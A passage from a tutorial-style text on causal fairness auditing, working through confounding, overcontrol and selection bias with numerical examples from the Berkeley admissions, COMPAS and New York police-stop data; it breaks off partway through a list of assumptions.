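If no factor is frozen, the average is the ordinary one among people with A = a. If all the confounding factors are frozen, learning A no longer changes the mix of relevant backgrounds, and the average equals the one under do(A=a). In the running example, candidates with belief 1 score −0.4 on average. Freezing U_Z lowers the average to −0.7, and the difference of +0.3 is the spurious effect.

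With two confounders, the analyst freezes one factor and then the other. Call the three resulting averages E₀, E₁ and E₂, according to how many factors are frozen. Then

E₀ − E₂ = (E₀ − E₁) + (E₁ − E₂).

The shares form a telescoping sum, so the intermediate average cancels and the shares always add up to the whole spurious effect. The same holds for any number of factors.

Plecko and Bareinboim illustrate the method with four variables. Their X is written A here. Bernoulli(p) means a variable that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

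- Z₁ is Bernoulli(0.5)
- Z₂ is Bernoulli(0.4 + 0.2Z₁)
- A is Bernoulli(0.3 + 0.2Z₁ + 0.2Z₂)
- Y = A + Z₁ + Z₂

Under do(A=1), the average of Y is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. Among people who actually have A = 1, Z₁ and Z₂ each equal 1 with probability 0.62, so the average of Y is 1 + 0.62 + 0.62 = 2.24. The spurious effect is the difference, 0.24.

Freezing the factor behind Z₁ returns the probability that Z₁ = 1 to 0.5. Given A = 1, the probability that Z₂ = 1 is 0.21/0.31 ≈ 0.677 when Z₁ = 1 and 0.10/0.19 ≈ 0.526 when Z₁ = 0. Since both values of Z₁ are now equally likely, the overall probability that Z₂ = 1 is the average of these two, 0.602.

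| Frozen factors | Probability that Z₁ = 1 | Probability that Z₂ = 1 | Average of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.62 | 2.240 |
| Z₁'s factor | 0.50 | 0.602 | 2.102 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.000 |

The factor behind Z₁ accounts for 0.138 of the spurious effect and the factor behind Z₂ for 0.102. Z₁'s factor has the larger share because it also influences Z₂. Freezing this factor removes 0.12 through Z₁ and 0.018 through Z₂. The paper reports 0.06 and 0.18 for the two shares because it uses the fraction 0.21/0.31 for both values of Z₁.

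These shares are for people with A = 1. The spurious effect at A = 0 is −0.24, and it divides in the same proportions. The measured disparity of 1.48 is the sum of a total effect of 1 and a bias of 0.48. About 0.276 of the bias comes from Z₁'s factor and 0.204 from Z₂'s.

### Why the order matters

The calculation froze Z₁'s factor first, following the direction of causation. Plecko and Bareinboim prove that data on the confounders are enough to compute every share if the factors are frozen in this order and each confounder has its own independent factor. If the order is reversed, those data may not be enough.

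To freeze Z₂'s factor first, we need to know how each person's Z₂ would change if their Z₁ were different. One possible rule is that 40% of people have Z₂ = 1 regardless of Z₁, 40% have Z₂ = 0 regardless, and 20% have the same value as Z₁. Another is that 60% have the same value as Z₁ and 40% have the opposite value. Under both rules, Z₂ equals 1 with probability 0.6 when Z₁ = 1 and 0.4 when Z₁ = 0, so no dataset of these variables can distinguish the rules, even though they give different shares.

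| Order and rule | Share of Z₁'s factor | Share of Z₂'s factor |
|---|---|---|
| Z₁'s factor first, either rule | 0.138 | 0.102 |
| Z₂'s factor first, 20% have the same value as Z₁ | 0.163 | 0.077 |
| Z₂'s factor first, 60% same and 40% opposite | 0.240 | 0 |

In the last row, people of both types are equally likely to have A = 1, so knowing A doesn't help predict Z₂'s factor, and freezing that factor changes nothing. Plecko and Bareinboim make the same point with two models that generate identical data. When only the second factor is frozen, the average output among people with A = 0 is 1 in one model and 0.93 in the other.

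The causal order does not always determine which confounder to freeze first, because two confounders may have no causal link between them. In the hiring example with status and age, both factors raise conservatism and the score. For candidates with belief 1, the spurious effect is +0.4. If the analyst freezes status first, its share is 0.1 and that of age is 0.3. If the analyst freezes age first, the shares swap. The factor frozen second gets the larger share because, once the first can no longer account for a candidate's conservatism, the second has to account for more of it. The linear formula assigned 0.2 to each.

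The same thing happens in one of the paper's examples, where two unobserved factors each influence the attribute and one other variable. The paper attributes 1/24 of a point to one factor and 1/8 to the other. The graph allows either order, and reversing it swaps the two numbers, but the total spurious effect stays at 1/6. An auditor who reports shares for individual confounders should therefore state the order and, if the graph allows several, show whether the shares change.

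### Sex and age in the COMPAS data

Plecko and Bareinboim applied their method to the COMPAS predictions of reoffending, with race as the protected attribute. They estimated a spurious effect of −0.026 for White defendants, which means that these defendants' average predicted risk was 2.6 percentage points lower than the average prediction would be if all defendants were White.

| Source | Spurious effect for White defendants | 95% interval |
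|---|---|---|
| Sex | −0.004 | ±0.002 |
| Age | −0.022 | ±0.004 |
| Total | −0.026 | ±0.004 |

Age accounts for about 85% of the total, probably because White defendants in the data are older on average and older defendants get lower predictions. Because the bias formula subtracts the spurious effect for White defendants, this adds 2.6 points to the disparity between non-White and White defendants. The full bias also includes the spurious effect for non-White defendants.

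The calculation froze the factor for sex before the factor for age. If neither causes the other, the reverse order is equally defensible and might give somewhat different shares. The intervals come from resampling the data, so they reflect sampling variation but not uncertainty about the order or the causal graph.

### Attributes fixed at birth

The COMPAS graph allows for unobserved common causes of age and race but does not specify them. Belief forms over a lifetime, so wealth can influence it, but nothing that happens after birth can cause a person's ancestry, sex at birth or year of birth. Any confounders of these attributes must come from before birth or from the way the population was assembled.

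Family history is one possible confounder, because children inherit both their ethnicity and much of their economic position from their parents, and that position affects their later scores. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses birthplace as its example of a confounder. Families of different origins live in different regions, and the region where children grow up affects their schooling. Unlike a birthplace, which precedes anything that happens to the person, a current address may be a consequence of race. Plecko and Bareinboim mention redlining, in which lenders reject applicants because of their zip code. If housing discrimination helped determine where those applicants live, the zip code is a mediator, and its contribution belongs to the effect of race.

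Birth cohort can similarly link race and age, since changes in migration or birth rates make the ethnic mix of people born in 1960 differ from that of people born in 2000. Many causal graphs represent such links with a two-headed arrow, which stands for unobserved common causes. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) studies disparities in the time until an event, Y, and draws the spurious path as A ↔ Z → Y. Comparing people with the same Z still closes this path.

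Common causes are harder to find for sex. Whether a child is a boy or a girl depends very little on the parents' wealth, region or ethnicity, so we should expect almost no confounding in a complete birth cohort. Sex and background can still be associated among the people an auditor observes. Women live longer, so older people are more often women. At the startup described earlier, female applicants tended to be younger, presumably because of who chose to apply. In cases like these, age behaves like a confounder in the data, and controlling for it removes its contribution, but the link between age and sex comes from selection.

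These distinctions affect how to read automated audits. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) describes a tool that divides the spurious effect among several confounders in causal order. In one example, the confounders are native country and a variable called "relationship", and the analysis attributes the disparity mainly to confounding by relationship, with a note that this is speculative. If that variable records a person's household role, such as husband or wife, it cannot cause an attribute fixed at birth. For an attribute like sex, it would be a consequence, and the tool would have counted part of the causal effect as confounding bias.

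## The part due to controlling for consequences of the attribute

In the running example, controlling for socio-economic status changes the slope of the score on belief from −0.4 to −0.7, which is the total effect. An auditor might also control for the previous employer to make the comparison fairer, but this would change the slope to −0.5. The difference of +0.2 from the total effect is overcontrol bias.

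The bias arises because the previous employer is a mediator. Suppose a liberal with belief 0 and a conservative with belief 1 have equal status and both have M = 0.5. That value is expected for the conservative, but the expected value for the liberal is M = 0. The liberal therefore comes from an employer more typical of conservatives and loses 0.2 points for it. On average, such a pair differs by only 0.5 points, while typical candidates with these beliefs differ by 0.7. Controlling for the employer understates the penalty for conservatism because it compares conservatives with liberals who have also lost points for their employer.

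### The linear formula

Let belief affect the employer variable with coefficient η, and let the employer affect the score with coefficient δ:

- M = ηA + U_M
- Y = βA + δM + U

Here β is the direct effect of belief, and U represents everything else that affects the score. Suppose that the auditor has already controlled for status, so that U_M and U are independent of belief and of each other. Substituting the equation for M into the equation for Y gives

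Y = (β + δη)A + δU_M + U,

so the total effect is β + δη. If the auditor also holds M fixed, the term δM becomes a constant and the slope on belief is β. Therefore

overcontrol bias = β − (β + δη) = −δη.

With η = 0.5 and δ = −0.4, the bias is −(−0.4 × 0.5) = +0.2.

Detommaso and colleagues derive the same result from their general formula, in which bias comes from people's backgrounds shifting as the attribute changes. Among candidates with the same employer type m, the background factor U_M equals m − ηA. One more unit of conservatism goes with η fewer units of U_M, each of which contributes δ to the score. Conservatism and U_M are unrelated among all candidates of equal status, so controlling for employer type creates this link.

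Unlike the confounding formula, this one contains no variances, so the bias does not depend on how widely beliefs vary. It always has the opposite sign to the indirect effect. When the direct and indirect effects have the same sign, as in the example, controlling for the mediator understates the attribute's total effect. But if the system rewarded candidates from employers typical of conservatives, with δ = +0.4, the total effect would be −0.3, and controlling for the employer would still give −0.5, which overstates the penalty.

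The bias is small when little of the effect runs through the mediator. In the statin simulation described earlier, Detommaso and colleagues also controlled for cholesterol measured after treatment, through which the drug partly affects heart disease. This produced much less bias than leaving out the confounders.

### Controlling for a consequence of a mediator

An auditor can remove part of an indirect effect without controlling for the mediator itself. Suppose the data don't record employer type directly but include an industry code that reflects it imperfectly. The code is D = M + U_D, where U_D is independent noise. Employer types vary less among candidates who share a code than in the whole population, but they still vary.

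How much of the effect disappears depends on the quality of the code. Let

λ = Var(U_M) / [Var(U_M) + Var(U_D)].

This is the share of the variation in the code, among candidates with the same belief, that comes from the employer type. The best estimate of M for a candidate with belief a and code d is (1 − λ)ηa + λd. With the code held fixed, one more unit of conservatism still raises the expected M by (1 − λ)η, so the control removes only the fraction λ of the indirect effect:

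overcontrol bias = −λδη.

| Variance of the noise in the code | λ | Slope on belief | Overcontrol bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the code equals M) | 1 | −0.50 | +0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | −0.54 | +0.16 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.60 | +0.10 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.66 | +0.04 |

For this reason, the standard criterion for choosing controls, which Detommaso and colleagues restate, excludes the descendants of mediators as well as the mediators. Some consequences of the attribute are harmless to control for. For example, conservative candidates may read different magazines. If reading habits do not influence the employer or the score, and share no hidden causes with them, controlling for reading habits leaves the slope at −0.7 and only makes the estimate less precise.

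### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

The best-known disparity that disappears after controlling for another variable is in graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) analysed 12,763 applications for the fall 1973 quarter. Berkeley admitted about 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. If it had admitted men and women at the same overall rate, about 277 more women would have got in.

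Individual departments made most of the decisions, so the researchers looked for the departments responsible for the disparity. Of the 85 they could test, only four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26 women. Six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64 men. Bickel and colleagues then calculated how many women each department would have admitted if it had accepted women at the same rate as all its applicants. The campus total was 1,433 women, 60 fewer than the 1,493 Berkeley actually admitted.

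The shortfall of 277 women seems to disappear because women applied more often to departments that rejected most of their applicants. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English but only 2% of those to mechanical engineering. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, a teaching page based on a statistics textbook, gives admission rates for the six largest departments, which received over a third of all applications.

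| Department | Men's admission rate | Women's admission rate | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

The gap in these departments is about 14 points before rounding, wider than the 10 points for the whole campus. The toy model of Berkeley in the opening section reproduces this 14-point gap. Yet women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments. A companion page from the University of Pennsylvania averages the rates using the same department weights for both sexes, which gives 39% for men and 43% for women. Controlling for department thus turns a 14-point gap in favour of men into a 4-point gap in favour of women.

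If nothing else distorts the comparison, the 14 points are the total effect of being male. Department is a mediator, so controlling for it introduces an overcontrol bias of −18 points. But Bickel and colleagues wanted to know whether admissions committees treated women worse than men, for which the relevant comparison is within departments. They concluded that the committees seemed fair on the whole.

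They still thought women were disadvantaged, because education and socialisation had already steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. The departments that were easier to enter tended to require more mathematics, for which women were often less prepared. An analyst who reported only the figures within departments would leave this out.

### Included variable bias in police stops

Similar choices arise in court. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, which is an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group, whatever the intention. The Supreme Court established the disparate impact doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees, and the Court found the diploma had little relation to job performance.

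The legal scholar Ian Ayres considered testing for discrimination in that case with a regression that controlled for the diploma. The estimated effect of race would probably shrink, because the control removes the mechanism under dispute. Ayres calls this included variable bias, in contrast to omitted variable bias, which comes from having too few controls.

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, studied the problem in 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. An officer may frisk a stopped person who seems to be carrying a weapon. Officers frisked 44% of White, 57% of Black and 58% of Hispanic pedestrians, so the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic pedestrians as for White ones. When the researchers controlled for everything that officers had recorded before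 the frisk, including the location, the suspected crime and the reasons for the stop, the ratio fell to about 1.2.

If a court uses the raw ratio, it ignores any real differences in the likelihood of finding a weapon. Using the adjusted ratio instead means treating every recorded circumstance as a good reason to frisk, even one that has nothing to do with weapons. For example, if officers frisk more people in certain neighbourhoods where weapons are no more common, controlling for location hides the resulting disparity.

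Jung and colleagues propose a middle course. They use all the recorded variables to estimate the probability that a frisk would find a weapon, then compare frisk rates among people with the same estimated probability. A circumstance therefore affects the comparison only to the extent that it predicts weapons. In the New York data, this method gave substantially larger disparities than the regression with every control.

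Another test of the method used ten million simulated stops, in which the decision to frisk depended on the recorded circumstances but not directly on race. At equal risk, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians as for White ones. In a sample of 100,000 stops, the regression with every control found similar frisk rates for all groups. That result was correct about the direct use of race, but it missed the disparity at equal risk, which the proposed method recovered almost exactly.

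Defenders of extensive controls can reply that officers notice things they do not write down. If the people they frisk gave more suspicious answers than the people they don't, a model trained on frisks will overstate the risk of those who weren't frisked. Jung and colleagues accept this and check how much an unrecorded factor could change their results. A later version, *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, bounds the true disparity for a given average error in the risk estimates. It still concludes that traditional tests can substantially underestimate disparities.

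Included variable bias overlaps with overcontrol bias, but each is an error in estimating a different quantity. Jung and colleagues want to estimate the disparity among people who pose an equal risk, not the causal effect of race, which they consider hard even to define. An auditor who wanted the total effect of race would object even to controlling for risk, because race may affect risk through where people live and what they experience. Risk would then be a mediator, and controlling for it would remove part of the effect.

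### When holding a mediator fixed is right

The slope of −0.5 is a biased estimate of the total effect of belief on the score, but it equals the direct effect. Overcontrol is therefore a mistake only when the goal is to estimate the total effect. A candidate who asks whether the system itself penalises conservatism, apart from anything in the employment history, needs the employer held fixed. Researchers studying pay gaps face the same choice about occupation. Controlling for it helps to show whether employers pay men and women differently for similar work, but leaves out any effect of sex on the work people do.

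In *Counterfactual fairness*, Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020) define a fair model in terms of direct effects alone, and use the Berkeley admissions example to motivate the definition. They allow a model to use a mediator only if it is relevant to the problem and does not directly measure the protected attribute. For a loan, income would usually qualify, but the race of the applicant's mother would not. The size of the direct effect depends on which mediators are listed, so choosing them also determines how much unfairness there is to remove.

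That choice is hard to make on statistical grounds. In *Griggs*, the diploma was a mediator between race and promotion, and the case turned on whether the requirement was justified. Traag and Waltman describe the outcome as a "diploma bias" that produced a racial disparity, without any racial bias in the hiring decision itself. If the job had really needed the diploma, holding it fixed would have been easier to defend. (The legal and moral status of indirect effects is a question for the discussion of discrimination.)

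An auditor may also consider some mediators legitimate and others not. For this purpose, Binkyte and colleagues describe path-specific effects, in which the attribute changes along chosen paths and keeps its old value along the rest. Suppose 0.1 of the 0.5-point direct penalty for conservatism works through the wording of the application letter. An auditor who accepts the previous employer as a legitimate criterion, but not the wording, would add the remaining direct effect of −0.4 to the −0.1 through the letter, for a total of −0.5. Controlling for both mediators would give −0.4 and leave out the penalty for wording.

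### Controlled and natural direct effects

There are two common ways to define a direct effect. The controlled direct effect fixes the mediator at one value m for everyone:

CDE(m) = E[Y | do(A=1, M=m)] − E[Y | do(A=0, M=m)].

The natural direct effect is the one defined in the opening section, where each person keeps the mediator value they would have with A = 0. Write Y_{1,M_0} for the output with A set to 1 and the mediator at that value. Then

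NDE = E[Y_{1,M_0}] − E[Y_0].

Its counterpart, the natural indirect effect, changes only the mediator:

NIE = E[Y_{0,M_1}] − E[Y_0].

In the running example, the controlled and natural direct effects are both −0.5 because the equations are linear and contain no interaction between belief and employer. In the Berkeley data, the two effects differ. Let A = 1 stand for men, and assume that no unrecorded factor affects both the choice of department and the admission decision. Such a factor would make the department a collider as well as a mediator, which complicates the split. Under this assumption, the controlled direct effect of being male is −20 points in department A, +3 in C and +4 in E. To calculate the natural effects, we can combine the department choices of one sex with the admission rates of the other.

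| | At men's admission rates | At women's admission rates |
|---|---|---|
| Men's choice of departments | 44.5% | 51.5% |
| Women's choice of departments | 30.3% | 30.3% |

If women kept their choices of department but faced men's admission rates, 30.3% would still get in, so the natural direct effect is zero. If they kept their own admission rates but chose departments as men do, 51.5% would get in, so the natural indirect effect is +21.2 points. The two effects do not add up to the total effect of +14.2 points. Most of the discrepancy comes from department A, which admitted women at a much higher rate than men but received only 6% of women's applications.

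The parts do add up if we make the changes one after the other. Giving women men's admission rates changes nothing, and then giving them men's department choices adds 14.2 points. In the other order, men's department choices add 21.2 points and men's admission rates subtract 7.0. We can therefore get a direct effect of zero or −7 points from the same data, depending on whose department choices we hold fixed.

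To estimate a controlled direct effect, the auditor must have recorded all common causes of the attribute and the output, and of the mediator and the output. Both groups must also occur at the chosen value of the mediator. For example, data from a department with no female applicants can't show how it would treat them. An experiment can sometimes meet these conditions. In a correspondence audit, the matched applications list the same employers, so the audit estimates a controlled direct effect of the résumé's signal of the attribute.

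The natural effects also require assuming that the mediator value a person would have with A = 0 is independent of the output the person would get with A = 1 and the mediator fixed. This assumption is called "cross-world" because the two situations can never both occur for the same person. Imai and Jiang (2020) point out in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* that even randomising the mediators does not satisfy it. In the running example it holds among candidates of equal status because the background factors for the employer and the score are independent, but with real data the auditor has to argue for it.

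### The causal explanation formula

Controlling for a mediator throws the indirect effect away. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, keep it and report it separately. Their causal explanation formula splits the measured disparity between two groups into a direct, an indirect and a spurious part. In the notation used here, the definitions for a change from A = 0 to A = 1 are:

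- direct effect among people with A = a: DE₀₁(a) = E[Y_{1,M_0} | A=a] − E[Y_0 | A=a]
- indirect effect among people with A = a: IE₀₁(a) = E[Y_{0,M_1} | A=a] − E[Y_0 | A=a]
- spurious effect: SE₀₁ = E[Y_0 | A=1] − E[Y | A=0]

The first two are natural effects within one group. The spurious effect is the bias from the earlier two-group split, with everyone at A = 0. The formula is

measured disparity = SE₀₁ + IE₀₁(1) − DE₁₀(1).

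The direct effect has reversed subscripts and a minus sign because it describes the opposite change, from A = 1 to A = 0, with the mediators left at their actual values. The same reversal made the parts add up in the Berkeley example. When the formula is written out, every intermediate average appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These averages cancel, so the formula holds for any structural causal model, linear or not.

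In the running example, we can compare candidates with belief 0 and candidates with belief 1 by changing one thing at a time.

| Candidates | Average score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Belief 0, as they are | 0 | |
| Belief 1, if they had belief 0 and the employers that go with it | +0.3 | +0.3, spurious |
| Belief 1, if they had belief 0 but kept their actual employers | +0.1 | −0.2, indirect |
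| Belief 1, as they are | −0.4 | −0.5, direct |

Here DE₁₀(1) is +0.5, because conservative candidates would gain half a point if the system treated them as liberals while their employers stayed the same. Subtracting it gives 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.4, the measured disparity.

Zhang and Bareinboim also give a version based on the other group:

measured disparity = DE₀₁(0) − SE₁₀ − IE₁₀(0).

The running example gives −0.5 − (−0.3) − 0.2 = −0.4 again. In linear models, the two versions always give the same value for each part, and the parts add up. In other models, the values can differ between versions, so an auditor should state which version they used.

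In their simulations, the total disparity did not reveal the separate effects behind it. In one, changing only the attribute lowered the chance of a positive decision by about 81 percentage points, and changing only the mediator lowered it by about 80, but changing both left it almost the same. The measured disparity was under one point. In another, a company hired based only on education, and more educated applicants were less religious. The company hired no believers, but the direct and indirect effects of belief were zero and the whole disparity was spurious.

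The formula can also help to choose a remedy. In a simulated threshold decision with a disparity of 0.352, the spurious part was 0.231, the direct part 0.075 and the indirect part 0.046. Removing the direct path would have left a disparity of 0.277, while removing the spurious path would have left 0.121. (One line of the paper prints the spurious and indirect values in swapped order, but its later results match the order given here.)

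The parts of the formula correspond to the terms used so far as follows.

| Part of the formula | Running example | Corresponding term |
|---|---|---|
| SE₀₁ | +0.3 | confounding bias, with the A = 1 group as reference |
| IE₀₁(1) | −0.2 | the indirect part of the total effect |
| −DE₁₀(1) | −0.5 | the direct part of the total effect |

The table has no row for overcontrol bias because the formula measures the disparity without holding the mediator fixed. The bias appears only when an auditor controls for the mediator and reads the result as a total effect. In a linear model, it equals the indirect effect with its sign reversed, which is +0.2 here. The table has no row for selection bias either, because the formula treats the people in the data as the whole population of interest.

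## The part due to selection

Auditors seldom have data on everyone a system could affect. They see only the applicants who were shortlisted, the borrowers who got a loan or the pedestrians an officer stopped. If the attribute and the output both influence who enters the data, they become associated in it, as in the labour union example.

Suppose there are 200 conservative and 200 liberal candidates, and half of each group have high scores. A recruiter shortlists 10% of liberals with low scores. A high score raises the chance of being shortlisted by 40 percentage points, and so does being conservative.

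| | All candidates | Shortlisted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives with high scores | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Conservatives with low scores | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Liberals with high scores | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Liberals with low scores | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Share of conservatives with high scores | 50% | 64% | 17% |
| Share of liberals with high scores | 50% | 83% | 36% |

On the shortlist, 83% of liberals have high scores but only 64% of conservatives do. The recruiter's preference got some conservatives onto the list despite low scores, while most liberals needed a high score. The gap among rejected candidates is also 19 points, because a conservative the recruiter rejected probably had a low score. Belief has no effect on scores here, so the whole disparity of −19 points is selection bias.

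### Controlling for a collider or losing the other records

An auditor with all 400 records might control for shortlisting by comparing conservatives with liberals in each column and averaging the differences. The auditor can correct this mistake by dropping the control, which recovers the true difference of zero. An auditor who has only the shortlist gets the same −19 points but cannot correct the error, because the other records are missing.

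Controlling for shortlisting and looking only at the shortlist can produce different biases. Suppose that a high score and being conservative each triple the chance of being shortlisted, from 10% to 30%, and that the two together raise it to 90%. With 100 people in each combination of score and politics, the shortlist contains 90 conservatives with high scores and 30 with low scores, and 30 liberals with high scores and 10 with low scores. On the shortlist, 75% of both conservatives and liberals have high scores, so looking only at the shortlist produces no bias. But among the rejected, 12.5% of conservatives and about 44% of liberals have high scores. Controlling for shortlisting would average the disparities among the shortlisted and the rejected, weighted by the size of each group, and produce a bias of about −19 points.

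A short formula explains the difference. Let s(a, y) be the probability that someone with attribute a and output y enters the data. The odds of a high score in each group change by the factor s(a, 1)/s(a, 0), so

odds ratio in the data = true odds ratio × [s(1,1) s(0,0)] / [s(1,0) s(0,1)].

The factor is (0.9 × 0.1)/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.36 in the first shortlist and (0.9 × 0.1)/(0.3 × 0.3) = 1 in the second. Selection does not change the odds ratio when the effects of the attribute and the output on the probability of selection multiply, but distorts it otherwise.

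Selection can bias a comparison even when the output does not affect who is selected. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves their loans. Suppose half of the applicants in each group have good credit and repay with probability 0.9, while the others repay with probability 0.6. The lender approves every liberal but only those conservatives who have good credit. Among approved borrowers, 90% of conservatives and 75% of liberals repay, although belief has no effect on repayment. Looking only at approved borrowers opens the path A → S ← credit → Y, where A is belief, S is approval and Y is repayment. If the auditor knows each borrower's credit, comparing only those with good credit removes the bias.

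### The linear formula

Suppose a recruiter gives each candidate a priority rating S after seeing the score:

- Y = τA + U_Y
- S = θA + φY + U_S

Here τ is the total effect of belief on the score, θ is the recruiter's own preference for conservatives, and φ is the weight the recruiter gives to the score. There is no confounder. U_Y and U_S have variance 1 and are independent of belief and of each other.

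Substituting the equation for Y gives S = (θ + φτ)A + φU_Y + U_S. For a candidate with belief a and rating s, the sum φU_Y + U_S must therefore equal s − (θ + φτ)a. The best estimate of U_Y is φ/(1 + φ²) times that sum, so

E[Y | A=a, S=s] = τa + [φ/(1 + φ²)] × [s − (θ + φτ)a].

Collecting the terms in a gives the slope on belief among candidates with the same rating:

- slope given S = (τ − φθ)/(1 + φ²)
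- selection bias = −φ(θ + φτ)/(1 + φ²)

Detommaso and colleagues derive the same result. The relevant background factor is the output's own, U_Y. It is unrelated to belief across all candidates but varies with belief among candidates with equal ratings.

If τ = −0.7, θ = 0 and φ = 1, the recruiter has no political preference and the rating is just the score plus noise. The slope given S is then −0.7/2 = −0.35, half the effect. If a conservative and a liberal have the same rating, the conservative has probably scored unusually well for a conservative, so comparing the two understates the penalty. A larger φ brings the slope even closer to zero, because the rating becomes almost a copy of the score and candidates with the same rating have nearly the same score.

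If τ = 0, θ = 1 and φ = 1, the system ignores belief, but the recruiter adds a point for each unit of conservatism. A conservative then needs a lower score than a liberal to reach the same rating, and the slope is −0.5. An auditor who controlled for the rating would conclude that the scoring system penalises conservatives, even though the only political preference is the recruiter's preference for conservatives.

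The bias is zero when φ = 0 or when θ + φτ = 0. In the second case, belief has no total effect on the rating. With τ = −0.7 and φ = 1, for example, a preference of θ = 0.7 exactly offsets the lower scores of conservatives, so the slope given S is the correct −0.7.

These figures are for candidates with the same rating. Keeping only candidates rated above a cutoff is a weaker form of conditioning, because their ratings still vary. If all the background factors are normally distributed and belief has variance 1, the regression slopes are as follows.

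| Candidates in the data | τ = −0.7, θ = 0, φ = 1 | τ = 0, θ = 1, φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.70 | 0 |
| Top half by rating | −0.50 | −0.27 |
| Top tenth by rating | −0.42 | −0.38 |
| Candidates with equal ratings | −0.35 | −0.50 |

In the statin simulation, the collider was severe headache, which can be a side effect of the drug or a result of heart disease. When Detommaso and colleagues controlled for it along with the confounders, the bias was smaller than with no controls, but larger than the overcontrol bias from controlling for cholesterol measured after treatment.

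A selected sample can also mislead without opening any path. *A roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases* distinguishes type I selection bias (collider bias) from type II (generalisability bias). Type II arises when the sample differs from the population on a variable that changes the size of the effect. In the modified coin example, where the system penalises conservatism only among the rich, a sample of rich candidates would give an effect of −20 points, which is correct for them but twice the population effect of −10.

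### The same arithmetic as confounding

Binkytė and colleagues derive closed forms for selection bias as well as confounding bias. For linear models, they build on a standard expression for the slope of one variable on another when a third is held fixed. Subtracting the raw slope b from that expression gives the bias from controlling for a collider:

bias = [b Cov(A,S)² − Cov(A,S) Cov(Y,S)] / [Var(A) Var(S) − Cov(A,S)²].

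If belief has variance 1, the case with τ = 0 has b = 0, both covariances equal to 1 and Var(S) = 3. The formula gives −1/(3 − 1) = −0.5, as before.

This is the covariance formula for confounding bias with S in place of Z and the sign reversed. Both formulas give the change in the slope when a variable is added to the regression. Adding a confounder removes bias, as when controlling for socio-economic status changes the slope from −0.4 to −0.7, while adding a collider creates it. An auditor who sees the slope change by 0.3 cannot tell from the regression output whether the new estimate is better or worse, because that depends on whether the added variable is a cause or a consequence of belief.

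### When selection looks like confounding

Selection can also link the attribute to an otherwise unrelated variable, as with the startup whose female applicants tended to be younger. Suppose a town has equal numbers of younger women, older women, younger men and older men, and a company there hires 30% of younger applicants and 50% of older ones, regardless of sex. If 60 younger and 20 older women apply, along with 40 younger and 40 older men, the company hires 28 of the 80 women (35%) and 32 of the 80 men (40%).

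Sex and age are linked here only because both influence who applies, so the path is sex → application ← age → hiring. Comparing applicants of the same age closes this path and removes the 5-point gap.

Plečko and Bareinboim divide a disparity into direct, indirect and spurious effects, with no separate quantity for selection, so a gap like this one counts as spurious when the data contain only applicants. The link between sex and age can be drawn in the graph as a two-headed arrow, and the calculation is the same whether the link came from shared causes or from the decision to apply.

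If everyone in the town applied, the company would hire 40% of women and 40% of men, and the disparity would disappear without any change to the hiring rule, whereas a disparity due to a real common cause would remain. An auditor who reports a spurious effect for an attribute fixed at birth should therefore say who is in the data and how they came to be included.

Adjusting for age works here because age is recorded and is the only thing besides sex that links applying to hiring. When the other cause of selection is unrecorded, analysts can't adjust for it. A dispute about police data centres on this problem.

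### The dispute over police records

Police forces record the people they stop, but not those they notice and leave alone. Most research on race and police decisions has ignored the difficulties this selection creates, according to *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024). The usual method compares how often officers use force against stopped people of different races, controlling for the circumstances of the stop.

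Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, argue that this method understates discrimination whenever officers also discriminate in deciding whom to stop. Their unit of analysis is the encounter, which begins when an officer sees a civilian. They imagine replacing that civilian with someone of another race in the same circumstances. Race may affect whether the officer stops the civilian, and both race and the stop may affect whether the officer uses force. The officer's suspicion affects both decisions but is not recorded.

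Suppose officers stop anyone in a serious situation, but in minor situations they stop only minority civilians. Of 100 stops of minority civilians, 70 are serious and 30 are minor. Officers use force in 30% of serious stops and 10% of minor ones, whatever the person's race. They therefore use force in 21 + 3 = 24 of these 100 stops. All stops of White civilians are serious, so officers use force in 30% of them.

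If the 100 minority civilians had been White, officers would have stopped only 70 of them and used force against 21. Being from a minority led to force against three more people, an effect of +3 percentage points. In the records, however, officers use force less often against minority civilians, by 6 points. Controlling for seriousness would not recover the +3 effect, because it comes entirely from stops that officers would not have made if the civilians had been White.

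Knox and colleagues derive the correction for this case. Let ρ be the share of recorded minority stops that would not have occurred if the civilian had been White. Then

effect on stopped minority civilians = measured difference + ρ × rate of force in White stops.

In the example, this is −6 + 0.3 × 30 = +3 points. The correction rests on four assumptions:

- Officers use force only in stops that they record.
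- Officers never stop a White civilian in circumstances where they would let a minority civilian pass.
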